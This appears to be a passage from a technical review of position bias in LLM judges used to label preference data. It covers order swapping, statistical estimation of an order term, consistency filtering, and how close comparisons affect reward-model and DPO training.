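Wang and colleagues also varied the number of samples for ChatGPT, using both orders, and found that accuracy stopped improving after about three. Sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 worked better than 0.2 or 1.4. Samples drawn at a low temperature are nearly the same, so averaging them adds little, while a high temperature makes each judgment worse.

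### Swapping with newer judges

Soumik (2026) compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt, in a paper that shares the main title *Judging the Judges* with the study by Shi and colleagues. The judges were run between April and June 2025 and could call ties. One strategy, tie labelling with the plain prompt, records a tie whenever the two orders give different verdicts. Another applies the same rule to a longer prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria. The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the human label on 400 MT-Bench comparisons.

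| Judge | Plain prompt | Plain prompt, swapped | Reasoning, one order | Reasoning and criteria, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Swapping alone helped every judge, by 0.7 to 4.7 points. Only the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The combined strategy gained up to 11.5 points. The table has no column for the combined prompt in a single order, so it cannot show how much of that gain came from swapping.

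The tie rule makes these figures harder to interpret. People called a tie on 24% of the comparisons, while every judge except Claude called one on only 3% or 4% with the plain prompt. Swapping raised those four judges' tie rates to between 13% and 21%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from predicting ties more often, which would not show that the remaining winners are more accurate.

In the LLMBar benchmark, one response in each pair is clearly better, so a tie always counts as an error. Swapping lowered agreement there for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. If a judge reverses on 20% of pairs, a single call still gets about half of those pairs right, so scoring them all as ties lowers agreement by about ten points. Soumik advises against swapping on such data, but a developer who discards reversed pairs doesn't store wrong labels for them. The result is evidence against scoring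 reversals as ties when ties can't be correct, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the labels that consistency filtering keeps.

Claude produced fewer ties with the combined strategy (12%) than with plain swapping (33%), and the tie counts suggest this was mainly because the longer prompt made Claude less likely to call a tie outright. In one order, Claude already called ties on 24% of pairs with the plain prompt but on only 4% with reasoning, and swapping added about eight or nine points in either case. Soumik instead attributes the difference to the stronger prompt making verdicts more consistent between the orders.

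Position bias was at most 0.04 for these judges, which Soumik calls negligible. The measure is the share of verdicts for the first slot minus the share for the second, on 50 pairs of identical responses. But identical responses are the easiest to call a tie, and a judge that does so can still follow position when two different responses are close. Order effects in opposite directions also cancel out in this measure. On MT-Bench, swapping turned between 8% and 18% of all pairs from wins into ties, so these judges' answers depended on order, or at least varied between calls.

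### Balancing more than two options

When a judge scores one response at a time, its prompt usually lists what each score means, and the order of that list can affect the score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that Gemma-3-27B, when scoring news summaries, chose the last option in a list of five scores 31.4% of the time and the first option 11.5% of the time. Each score appeared equally often in every position, so a judge that ignored order would have chosen each position 20% of the time.

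To achieve that balance, the experimenters used ten orders. They started with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, moved the first score to the end to get 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and continued until they had five rotations. They did the same starting from 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Each score appears twice in each position across the ten lists, and the judge's final score is the mean over all ten.

Balancing the orders improved agreement with human ratings, and the experimenters measured how much of that gain simpler procedures achieved. Ten calls with one fixed order achieved 8% of the gain, three different orders 70%, and five orders 87%. Repeating one order doesn't remove the order effect, and it hardly reduced noise because sampling randomness was off and the ten calls were nearly identical. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones, so a few random orders are usually enough.

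The experimenters also estimated the position effect statistically, separating it from the content of the response and the judge's general leniency. They then tried to reduce it by changing the prompt. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options reduced the effect by only 1%, which is consistent with what Wang and colleagues found for pairs. Asking for a step-by-step check reduced it by 8%, and including two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by 34%.

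These effects can change the preference labels that a pipeline derives from scores. Switching from a fixed order to the balanced average changed which of four candidate responses scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. On those prompts, a pipeline that pairs the best response with the worst would train on different pairs.

### Weighting by position while training a judge

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, address the order effect earlier, while training the judge. Their judge compares two pieces of creative writing and gives each a score from 0 to 10. To prepare it, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write example judgments for 1,000 pairs in both orders. Claude gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time. They kept only the 500 pairs for which Claude's scores matched the known preference in both orders.

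Reinforcement learning then rewards the judge for scoring the preferred response higher. Because the training data contain each pair in both orders, always choosing the first slot earns nothing on average. Jia and colleagues report that the judge's share of first-slot choices does approach one half, but it still varies from one batch of training examples to the next. To reduce this variation, they multiply the advantage, which sets the size and direction of each training update, by a weight whenever the judge is right:

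- preferred response first: number of second-slot choices in the batch ÷ half the batch size
- preferred response second: number of first-slot choices in the batch ÷ half the batch size

Suppose the judge chooses the first response in 40 of a batch's 64 judgments and the second in the other 24. A correct choice of the first response then gets a weight of 24/32 = 0.75, and a correct choice of the second gets 40/32 = 1.25. The judge therefore learns more from correct choices that go against its current preference for the first position.

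The weights depend only on the batch total. If position sways the judge towards the first slot on some pairs and towards the second on equally many others, the total is balanced, both weights equal 1, and the method corrects nothing. A judge trained this way may still need to be queried in both orders when it labels pairs.

### Fitting scores and an order term together

The methods so far either cancel the order effect or try to make it smaller. Estimation instead includes it in the model as an unknown quantity. Each response i has a score s_i, which estimates its latent reward, and the judge has an order term b. The gap Δ in the order-term model is then s_i − s_j. Cai and colleagues build on the 1977 version by Davidson and Beaver, in which each item has a strength e^(s_i) and coming first multiplies an item's odds by e^b.

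The model can be fitted with logistic regression. Each verdict is one row of data, with +1 in the column for i, −1 in the column for j, and +1 or −1 in a final column that records which came first. The regression finds the scores and the value of b that make the observed verdicts most probable. The label is then σ(s_i − s_j), which leaves out b. DIAL, the method of Cai and colleagues, fits b and the scores separately for each judge.

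Take the earlier cycle, in which three responses with rewards of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 gave log-odds of 1.2 (A before B), 1.2 (B before C) and 0.6 (C before A) for whichever came first. Adding up the three gives

(s_A − s_B + b) + (s_B − s_C + b) + (s_C − s_A + b) = 3b.

The scores cancel, so 3b = 3.0 and b = 1. Subtracting b from each measured difference leaves 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4, which are the true reward differences. The order effect can be fully recovered even though the judge never compared any pair in both orders.

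### When b can be separated from the scores

Cai and colleagues prove that this works exactly when the comparisons link all the items, directly or through other items, and at least one cycle of comparisons has order labels that do not cancel. The labels cancel if, going round the cycle, there are as many steps from the item shown first to the item shown second as there are steps the other way. If they cancel in every cycle, no amount of data can separate b from the scores.

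Comparing one pair in both orders is enough to estimate the order effect, because the two comparisons form a cycle. The step from A to B uses the comparison with A first, and the step back from B to A uses the comparison with B first. Each step counts as +1, so the total is 2.

A triangle also identifies b, whatever the order within each pair, because three steps of +1 or −1 can add up to 3, 1, −1 or −3, but never to zero. The same is true of any cycle with an odd number of steps.

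The method fails for a common evaluation design. Suppose responses A and B come from a new model, C and D come from a baseline, and the software compares each new response with each baseline response, always showing the new one first. The only cycle runs from A to C, to B, to D and back to A, and its labels are +1, −1, +1 and −1. Every prediction is a new response's score minus a baseline response's score, plus b. Raising the scores of A and B by 1 and lowering b by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged, so we can't tell from the data whether the new model is better or its responses benefit from being shown first. Showing any one of these pairs in the other order would let us distinguish the two.

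Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. If the gap is 0.5 and b is 1, making 100 independent calls in each order on a single pair gives a standard error of about 0.17 for b. With only a few verdicts, or if one item wins every comparison, the best-fitting values can be infinite.

### Tests with 21 judges

Cai and colleagues tested DIAL on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, three datasets with human preference labels. They queried 18 open-weight and three commercial judges in both orders, which gave over 410,000 judgments. The analysis excludes ties, which made up between 7% and 11% of these judgments. The estimated order terms differed between judges in size and direction, and judges with stronger order terms generally reversed more of their verdicts when the order was swapped.

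The main test uses deliberately unbalanced data. The experimenters took the five judges most sensitive to order, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-Small 3.2. For each pair of models, they kept every judgment in which the same model came first, but only 5% of the judgments with the order swapped. They then adjusted the resulting scores using 60 to 300 human labels and tested how well the adjusted scores predicted other human preferences.

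A model that ignored both the order and the identity of the judge predicted much worse on the unbalanced data, while DIAL's predictions stayed stable on all three datasets. The experimenters then added eight artificial judges that chose the first slot 90% of the time, regardless of content. Predictions from the methods without an order term got even worse, while DIAL's remained stable.

Keeping only 5% of the swapped judgments is a less severe restriction than it seems. Chatbot Arena contains 20 models and comparisons for 189 of the 190 possible pairs, so it has many triangles, and each triangle identifies b without any swapped judgments. This explains how DIAL could remain stable even when Cai and colleagues removed all of them. A design without odd cycles would have failed with no swapped judgments.

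Simulations can measure the estimation error directly because the true order terms are known. With ten items, four judges and 20,000 judgments, where the same item in each pair came first 75% of the time, the typical error in b was 0.039. Assuming no order effect gave an error of 0.68.

Developers should be careful with confidence intervals, because a judge's answers about one pair tend to be more alike than the model predicts. The answers share whatever is unusual about that pair. Cai and colleagues therefore calculate uncertainty by treating all of a judge's answers about a pair as one cluster. In the simulations, their 95% intervals for differences in human preference scores contained the true value 93% to 96% of the time. Intervals calculated as if every answer were independent were too narrow.

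### When each prompt has its own responses

These tests score models, each of which answers many prompts. A model's score measures its average performance, but a preference label must identify the better response to a particular prompt. If each response had its own score, that score would be based on only a few comparisons, and no comparison would connect responses to different prompts.

The missing connections don't matter because training needs only reward differences within a prompt. If b is the same for all prompts, swapped pairs from some prompts can identify it for the rest. But with two responses per prompt and no swapped pairs, the comparisons form no cycles, so b cannot be separated from each pair's reward gap.

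Estimating b doesn't even require scores. The ratio of pairs on which the judge picks the first slot twice to pairs on which it picks the second slot twice is e^(2b), so half the logarithm of this ratio estimates b. For GPT-4o-mini on the SummEval summaries, the counts were 27 and 273, which gives −1.16, very close to the −1.14 that Zhang and colleagues obtained with a full statistical model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the counts were 1 and 794, which gives −3.3, compared with −4.7 from the full model. A single pair determines most of the −3.3 estimate, so the order effect is clearly very strong, but its size is uncertain.

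The model that Zhang and colleagues use, BayesJudge, gives each pair its own preference parameter θ and tie parameter τ, and each judge an order parameter β. With response i first, the probabilities that the judge prefers i, calls a tie or prefers j are proportional to

e^(θ + β), e^τ and e^(−θ − β).

With j first, the sign of β changes. The likelihood of a pair is the product of the probabilities of the judge's two verdicts, one in each order. The log-odds of i over j are 2θ + 2β in one order and 2θ − 2β in the other. The tie parameter cancels from both log-odds. Adding them isolates θ and subtracting them isolates β, as in log-odds averaging. With only one order, the log-odds give only the sum of θ and β.

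Unlike DIAL, BayesJudge needs no links between pairs. It can also process comparisons as they arrive and combine the judge's verdicts with human labels. In a test with 1,000 artificial comparisons, it estimated β at 0.01 for a judge without an order effect and at 1.40 for one that favoured the first slot. When Zhang and colleagues used only one order, the estimate of β remained clearly wrong.

For an isolated pair with one verdict per order, however, even a perfect estimate of b can't show which response is better if the verdicts reverse. Leaving ties aside, the likelihood of choosing the first slot twice is σ(Δ + b) σ(−Δ + b). This is symmetric in Δ and highest at Δ = 0, so the estimated gap is zero unless other evidence favours one of the responses. Knowing b only changes how much the two verdicts count. For example, under a normal prior on reward gaps with mean 0 and variance 1, a pair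 on which the judge chooses i twice gets an estimated gap of 0.68 if b is 0 and 0.82 if b is 2. The second estimate is larger because the judge chose i once despite a bias towards the other slot.

A reward model can supply the missing links between prompts. It calculates a reward r from the text of the prompt and response, so what it learns from one pair affects its rewards for others. A developer could add the order term to the training loss for a pair that i won,

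−log σ(r_i − r_j + b) if i came first, and −log σ(r_i − r_j − b) if i came second,

fit b together with the reward model and drop it afterwards. Cai and colleagues prove a related result for scores that depend on a small number of known features. In that case b is identifiable if differences in those features can't reproduce the order labels. Random ordering would normally ensure this. If the software always put the stronger model's response first, though, the reward model could learn to reward that model's style by an extra b, and the order effect would end up in the rewards.

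If the judge's token probabilities are available, estimating b also reduces the number of calls. The developer queries a small sample in both orders to estimate b, then queries every other pair once. Subtracting b from the log-odds of the response shown first gives the reward gap. For 1,000 pairs with 5% queried in both orders, this takes 1,050 calls instead of 2,000.

### When the order effect differs between pairs

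All these estimates assume a single b for each judge, or at least for each judge and task. Cai and colleagues tested this assumption in a simulation by adding a random amount to b for each pair, with a standard deviation between 0 and 1, while DIAL still fitted a single value per judge. As the variation grew, the error in the average b rose from 0.039 to 0.114, and the correlation between the estimated and true rankings (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings) fell from 0.978 to 0.932. The 800 human labels alone gave a correlation of 0.894, so the judges' answers remained useful.

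These conditions are fairly favourable. The random amounts averaged out to zero for each judge and were unrelated to item quality, and each item took part in thousands of comparisons, so many of the deviations cancelled. The deviation in a single label has nothing to cancel it. Suppose b averages 1 but varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a developer queries a pair once and subtracts 1, the estimated gap is typically off by 0.5. When the true gap is 0.5 and the variation is normally distributed, the label favours the wrong response 16% of the time. Averaging the log-odds over both orders would avoid this error.

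Fitting a constant b can also hide an order effect. Suppose a judge sees every pair in both orders, and b is 2 on half of the pairs and −2 on the other half. The best-fitting single value is zero, so a test for an order effect would find none. With no order effect to subtract, the model fits the averages of the two orders, which shrinks a true gap of 1 to 0.45, just as swap-averaging does. GPT-4's reversals on MT-Bench split almost evenly between the two slots, which suggests that some real judges behave partly like this.

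A developer can check for such variation by estimating b separately for different types of prompt or different pairs of models and comparing the estimates. This check would have clearly shown the difference between Claude Haiku 4.5's order terms on factual answers and on news summaries.

Checks based on the judge's own comparisons cannot detect the error that arises when each response has its own first-slot advantage. In the earlier example, coming first adds 1 to the log-odds of i but only 0.2 to those of j, so averaging the log-odds overstates the gap between them by 0.4. If coming first adds 0.6 to the log-odds of a third response k, averaging also overstates the gap between i and k by 0.2 and the gap between k and j by 0.2. These errors add up just as differences in reward do, so a single reward fits all three comparisons perfectly. That reward is wrong because it includes half of each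 response's first-slot advantage, and only evidence from outside the judge, such as human labels, can reveal this.

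## What filtering does to close comparisons

Consistency filtering removes close pairs more often than clear ones, so the training data contain too many easy comparisons. The harm depends on what the reward model could have learned from the close pairs, which in turn depends on how random the judge's verdicts are.

### Coverage

A reward model can score responses that no judge has compared, because it computes rewards from features of the text. Theoretical work usually simplifies this to a weighted sum. Each response has a list φ of d features, such as the numbers a language model computes just before its last layer. Its reward is r = θ·φ, where θ is the list of weights that training has to estimate. The reward gap between two responses is then θ·x, where x is the difference between their features.

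For n retained pairs with feature differences x₁ to xₙ, the covariance of the feature differences is

Σ = (x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ) / n.

This matrix measures how much the retained pairs differ in each feature and combination of features. A reward difference has good coverage if the retained pairs differ a lot in the features that produce it.

Suppose there are only two features, accuracy and clarity. Of 100 retained pairs, 99 differ by one unit of accuracy and one differs by one unit of clarity. Σ then has 0.99 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If every label is about equally informative, the standard error of the clarity weight is about ten times that of the accuracy weight. If the filter also discards the clarity pair, any weight on clarity fits the data equally well.

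Filtering tends to remove pairs that differ only on criteria with little weight. If a unit of accuracy is worth 3 and a unit of clarity only 0.3, pairs that differ only in clarity have close scores, so they are the most likely to be filtered out. For example, the judges that Zarei and colleagues tested on separate criteria rarely named a consistent winner on fluency.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove how coverage limits what a policy can learn offline, that is, from a fixed set of comparisons. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and Σ is invertible, the estimated weights θ̂ satisfy

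√((θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ)) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. C is a constant, and γ falls quickly as the possible rewards get larger, because labels on very unequal pairs almost always name the same response. It follows that the error in the estimated gap of any pair is at most this bound multiplied by √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x). In the example, this factor is about 1 for a unit of accuracy and 10 for a unit of clarity.

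The paper's main theorem extends the bound to policies chosen by a pessimistic method, which rates each policy by the lowest average reward compatible with the data. The chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most a similar bound multiplied by a coverage factor for the best policy's responses. The data therefore need to cover only the features that distinguish good responses.

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which the policy that maximizes the estimated reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1, no matter how many comparisons it is trained on, while the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A response that rarely appears in the data can get a high estimated reward by chance, and maximizing the estimate favors such responses. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model as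 a rough form of pessimism.

The theorem also applies to filtered labels if the two calls are independent. The retained labels then still follow the Bradley–Terry model, with doubled rewards, so the bound applies with the n and Σ of the retained pairs. The independence assumption fails for a judge that always repeats its answers.

### A judge that always repeats its answers

Suppose four responses A, B, C and D have rewards of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 3, and the judge always gives the more probable verdict, with a bias of b = 0.8 toward the first slot. It picks the better response in both orders only if the gap in reward is larger than 0.8. The gaps among A, B and C are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, so the judge picks the first slot in both orders and the filter discards these three pairs. The filter keeps the three pairs that include D, whose gaps are 3, 2.7 and 2.4.

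D is the preferred response in all three labels that remain in the training data. Any rewards that rank D highest fit these labels perfectly, even if they rank A above C. This hardly matters if the policy can learn to write responses like D. But if D came from a much stronger model and the policy can only produce responses like the other three, the data won't train it to favor C.

Coverage alone does not reveal this problem. Zhu and colleagues note that if each response has its own reward, which corresponds to giving each response its own feature, the comparisons determine all reward differences as long as they connect the responses, directly or through others. D connects A, B and C, but their order is still lost because the labels don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they did, D would beat A slightly more often than it beat C, which would show that C is better than A. When a judge always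 picks D, D's win rates against A and C are equal, so they don't show which of the two is better.

Even with random verdicts, learning about close pairs indirectly takes many labels. For single verdicts without an order effect, estimating the gap between B and C from their comparisons with D takes about 15 times as many labels as comparing B and C directly. D wins 94% of its comparisons with B and 92% of those with C, so most labels are the same whichever of B and C is better.

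A reward model can sometimes learn the ranking of a filtered-out pair from other prompts. If C is better than B because it is clearer, the model can learn how much weight to give clarity from a retained pair on another prompt whose responses differ greatly in clarity. This works only for qualities that sometimes differ enough between responses to produce the same verdict in both presentation orders.

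### A judge with independent noise

The result changes if the judge samples its verdicts at random. Fisher information measures how much an observation contributes to estimating an unknown quantity. With n independent observations, each with information I, the variance of a good estimate is about 1/(nI). If b is known, the information about the gap in one pair of answers is

(1 + cosh Δ cosh b) / (cosh Δ + cosh b)².

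If the developer fits only the labels that survive the filter, the information per queried pair is

1 / (cosh Δ (cosh Δ + cosh b)).

This counts a discarded pair as zero. For b = 2, the two formulas give these values:

| Gap Δ | Pairs kept | Information in both answers | Information after filtering | Share of information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 0.210 | 0.210 | 100% |
| 1 | 29% | 0.242 | 0.122 | 51% |
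| 2 | 50% | 0.268 | 0.035 | 13% |
| 4 | 88% | 0.107 | 0.001 | 1% |

The filter discards most close pairs with almost no loss of information about them. It keeps most clear pairs, but it loses nearly all information about the size of the gap in each.

An inconsistent answer at a gap of zero gives no evidence about direction. If the judge picks the first slot in both orders, that result is equally likely whether the gap is 0.1 in favour of i or 0.1 in favour of j. All the evidence on which response is better comes from the 21% of pairs with consistent answers, which the filter keeps.

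At a gap of 4, the consistent answers are almost useless for estimating the gap. The better response wins in 99.97% of them and would win even more often at a gap of 6, so the labels look the same. The share of inconsistent answers differs much more, at 12% for a gap of 4 and about 2% for a gap of 6, but the filter discards these pairs. From 1,000 queried pairs with a gap of 4, about 879 survive. In roughly three out of four such samples, every surviving label favors the better response, which makes the best-fitting gap infinite.

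Part of this loss would occur even without an order effect. With b = 0, the filter keeps 65% of the information at a gap of 1, 27% at 2 and 4% at 4. The inconsistent answers it discards are then due to chance alone, but they would still have helped to show the size of the gap.

Recording inconsistent pairs as ties avoids the loss. Once b is known, the estimated gap is the same whether the judge picked the first slot twice or the second slot twice, so putting both cases in one category keeps all the information about the gap. Davidson's tie model can use all of this information, but ordinary training on half-credit labels still shrinks the gaps.

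Filtering mainly distorts the scale of the rewards when the judge is noisy, but it removes all information about the order of close responses when the judge repeats its answers. Real judges fall between these cases, and GPT-4o-mini is probably closer to the second because its verdicts are mostly repeatable.

### When the reward model is too simple

The analysis so far assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward. The same weights then fit every pair, so the mix of easy and close pairs affects only how precise the estimates are. If the model cannot represent the true reward, the fitted weights are a compromise that depends on which pairs are most common.

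Suppose a reward model's only feature is length. In 10% of pairs, the longer response adds something the user needs and is better by 3. In the other 90%, it adds padding and is worse by 0.5. Making every response longer would lower the average reward by 0.15. If the labels have no order effect, the longer response wins 43.5% of comparisons and the reward model learns a weight of −0.26 for length, which has the correct sign.

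Suppose the developer labels these pairs with a judge that has b = 0.8 and always repeats its answers, then applies the filter. The padding pairs have a gap of only 0.5, so the filter removes them all. The remaining labels are all correct, but every one favours the longer response, so the reward model learns to reward length without limit.

A noisy judge with b = 2 does less damage. The filter raises the share of pairs with useful additions from 10% to 26%, and the weight on length becomes −0.17. Doubling the log-odds without changing the mix of pairs would have moved the weight to −0.66, so the change in the mix cancels most of that penalty on length.

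Real reward models have many more features but still miss some distinctions, so it is safer to check what the filter removes. A developer can compare the length, topic and source of the retained pairs with those of the full set.

### Close pairs and an improving policy

Many pipelines collect new comparisons during training by sampling pairs of answers from the current policy. Suppose the policy answers correctly with probability p, and a judge can reliably tell a correct answer from an incorrect one but struggles to compare two correct ones. Two sampled answers differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p = 0.5, 18% when p = 0.9 and 2% when p = 0.99. As the policy improves, most pairs come to consist of two correct answers that differ only in clarity, completeness or style.

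As responses approach a ceiling on quality or become more alike, the gaps between them shrink. The filter then discards more of the data, just as further improvement comes to depend on close comparisons. Consistent with this, Xue and colleagues saw a sharp drop in agreed labels when they submitted nearly equal pairs. The discarded share doesn't have to grow from the start, because a policy that is right only 10% of the time produces more clear pairs as it improves, until it reaches 50%.

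### Do close pairs help or harm training?

Pipelines often remove close pairs on purpose. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, for example, describes keeping a helpfulness pair only if the best response scored above 6 out of 10 and at least 2 points higher than the worst. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for models that read scanned documents, in which several selection rules reduced 237,260 candidate pairs to 49,170.

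The training experiments on filtering select pairs by score margin, training loss or agreement with a reward model. None selects pairs by whether a judge picks the same response in both orders, so they give only indirect evidence about consistency filtering.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how the margin between two responses' ratings affects training. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs in which language models had rated every response, and divided the pairs into three groups by margin. They then trained a separate LLaMA-3-8B model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. The smaller the margin, the worse the model did on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4-Turbo's. The three training sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain this.

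*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also finds that close pairs train a policy poorly. It selects responses by how many standard deviations their reward lies above or below the mean. When the preferred response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one was one above, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-corrected win rate of only 34.63%. The most effective pairs usually combined a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it, which worked better than pairing the best response with the worst. Even the weakest combinations did not make the model worse than before DPO.

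Training only on close pairs can therefore still help a little, but Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that adding them to easier pairs does harm. They measured each pair's difficulty by its validation loss. They split the data in half, trained a model with DPO on one half and calculated its loss on each pair in the other. They repeated this with different splits until every pair had three scores, then averaged them.

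Gao and colleagues then trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets. On UltraFeedback, including the difficult half lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Presenting the pairs from easy to difficult did not work as well as leaving the difficult ones out. In a test with the Qwen-2.5 family on the smaller dataset, the best share of data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for one with 14 billion. They conclude that difficult pairs exceed a small model's capacity.

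A pair can have a high validation loss without having a small reward gap. If the model predicts equal rewards for both responses, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. A higher loss means the model gives the higher reward to the response that the label rejects. The pairs with the highest loss therefore include clear labeling mistakes and preferences the model has failed to learn, as well as near-ties.

Gao and colleagues tested whether wrong labels were responsible by reversing the labels on the most difficult 40% of one dataset. Performance still fell, and they concluded that label noise was not the main cause. But reversing helps only if more than half of those labels are wrong. If most of them are close to random, they will still be close to random after they are reversed. The test therefore can't rule out near-random labels, which are the kind of noise to expect on close pairs.

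Pang and colleagues ran Gao and colleagues' method with GPT-4.1 as the judge and got mixed results. On LLaMA-3-8B, the method raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-corrected rate fell slightly, from 9.4% to 8.9%. On the instruction-tuned version of the model, with different training data, the length-corrected rate was 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for ordinary DPO. The benefit of removing difficult pairs evidently depends on the model and the setup.

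### Learning from the preferred response alone

DPO can lower the probabilities of both responses in a pair, as long as the rejected response's probability falls more. Pang and colleagues suggest that this effect, called likelihood displacement, is why close pairs cause problems, since the probabilities of very similar responses are hard to separate.

They therefore ran DPO on the easier pairs first, and then used supervised fine-tuning on the 7,387 pairs with the smallest rating differences. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. The table shows the results for LLaMA-3-8B, including runs that moved more pairs from DPO to supervised fine-tuning.

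| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 7,387 closest pairs, DPO on the rest | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 18,653 closest pairs, DPO on the rest | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 30,653 closest pairs, DPO on the rest | 3.8% | 2.6% |

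In another comparison, Pang and colleagues ran the same DPO training on the easier pairs, then either stopped, continued with DPO on the close pairs or switched to supervised fine-tuning. Switching gave a higher length-corrected win rate than stopping, but the raw win rate changed little.

The gain doesn't extend to every benchmark. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, both win rates that Pang and colleagues report were lower with their method (16.6% and 26.3%) than with DPO on all pairs (20.4% and 31.2%). The table also shows that moving half the data to supervised fine-tuning removed almost all the benefit of DPO. Pairs with moderately small margins therefore seem worth using as comparisons, although the longer final stage may also have undone some of the earlier training.

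Both responses in a close pair are about equally good, so fine-tuning on either would probably have had a similar effect, and that effect isn't evidence that the close labels contained useful preferences. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) likewise finds that DPO depends mostly on the quality of the preferred responses and much less on that of the rejected ones. A developer who wants a model to reproduce good responses doesn't need to know which of two good ones is better, but supervised fine-tuning doesn't help the model learn a small but real preference, because the model never sees the comparison.

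The harm under DPO may also come partly from hard labels, which keep pushing up the gap between the two responses even if the judge would have preferred the chosen one only 55% of the time. Pang and colleagues did not test soft labels matched to each pair, and neither did Gao and colleagues in their main comparison. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, whose tie-aware losses removed most of the damage from adding tied pairs.

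### How much data a filter can remove

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) varies the amount of filtering. Its method turns each instruction into a checklist, and a judge scores two responses on every item. The paper compares choosing pairs by the difference in overall score with choosing them by the largest difference on any one item.

When the experimenters discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs, the choice between these filters made almost no difference. When they discarded the 90% with the smallest differences, performance fell sharply on both benchmarks, whichever filter they used. The experimenters took this as a sign that some of the harder pairs are useful.

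Another explanation is that too little training data remained. The dataset has about 130,000 instructions with two responses each, so removing 90% would leave roughly 13,000 pairs. The main experiments used two passes through the data in batches of 1,024. With the same settings, 13,000 pairs would give only about 25 updates, compared with about 100 when 40% of the data remain. Training on a random 10% of the pairs in the same way would have shown how much of the decline came from the smaller dataset, but the paper describes no such run.

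A filter can also improve a dataset by removing wrong labels. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored the responses in five public preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of the datasets, the reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels. They removed the pairs where it disagreed with the label, then trained two models, based on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on the filtered and unfiltered versions of each dataset. Filtering raised the average score over 14 benchmarks in all ten comparisons, by between 0.5 and 1.5 points.

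This filter resembles consistency filtering more than the others do, because it also keeps a label only when a second judgment supports it. But the second judgment comes from a different model, so it can catch errors that the first judge makes in both orders, which swapping the responses cannot detect.

The gains also depended on the mix of tasks. When Djuhera and colleagues pooled all five datasets and applied only the reward-model filter, the Llama model scored 51.7, below the 54.0 it reached with the best single dataset. A stricter recipe that also selected for well-written prompts scored 54.2, but its share of information-seeking prompts was 20 percentage points lower than in the best single dataset, and its share of reasoning prompts was 13 points lower. Adding 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs raised the score to 55.4. Adding another 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs,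 with prompts of only average quality, raised it to 56.0. The experiment changed both the number of pairs and the mix, but it shows that filters can remove useful pairs even when each rule seems sensible.

No published experiment seems to have taken one judge's answers in both orders and trained the same model on the consistent pairs, on averaged labels, and on a random subset the same size as the consistent one. The random subset is needed to distinguish the effect of which pairs are kept from the effect of how many are kept. The experiment would also have to tune the strength of training separately for each set of labels, since filtering can double the rewards.

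### Recovering what the filter discards

The most direct remedy is to send inconsistent pairs to a stronger judge. If the first judge is consistent on 70% of pairs, the stronger one reads only the other 30%. It also needs to see them in both orders, because a more capable judge can still have a large order effect. The human review that Wang and colleagues tested does this with people as the stronger judge. No judge can find a winner when two responses are equally good, so some of these pairs should remain ties.

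Better training can also make a judge consistent on more pairs. *J4R* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method that treats the two orders of a pair as equivalent versions of the same starting point. The drawback of simply adding each pair to the training data in both orders is that the judge learns from each copy separately. *J4R*'s training data consist of correct and incorrect answers to reasoning and mathematics problems, where the paper finds that judges are often so inconsistent that their answers resemble guessing.

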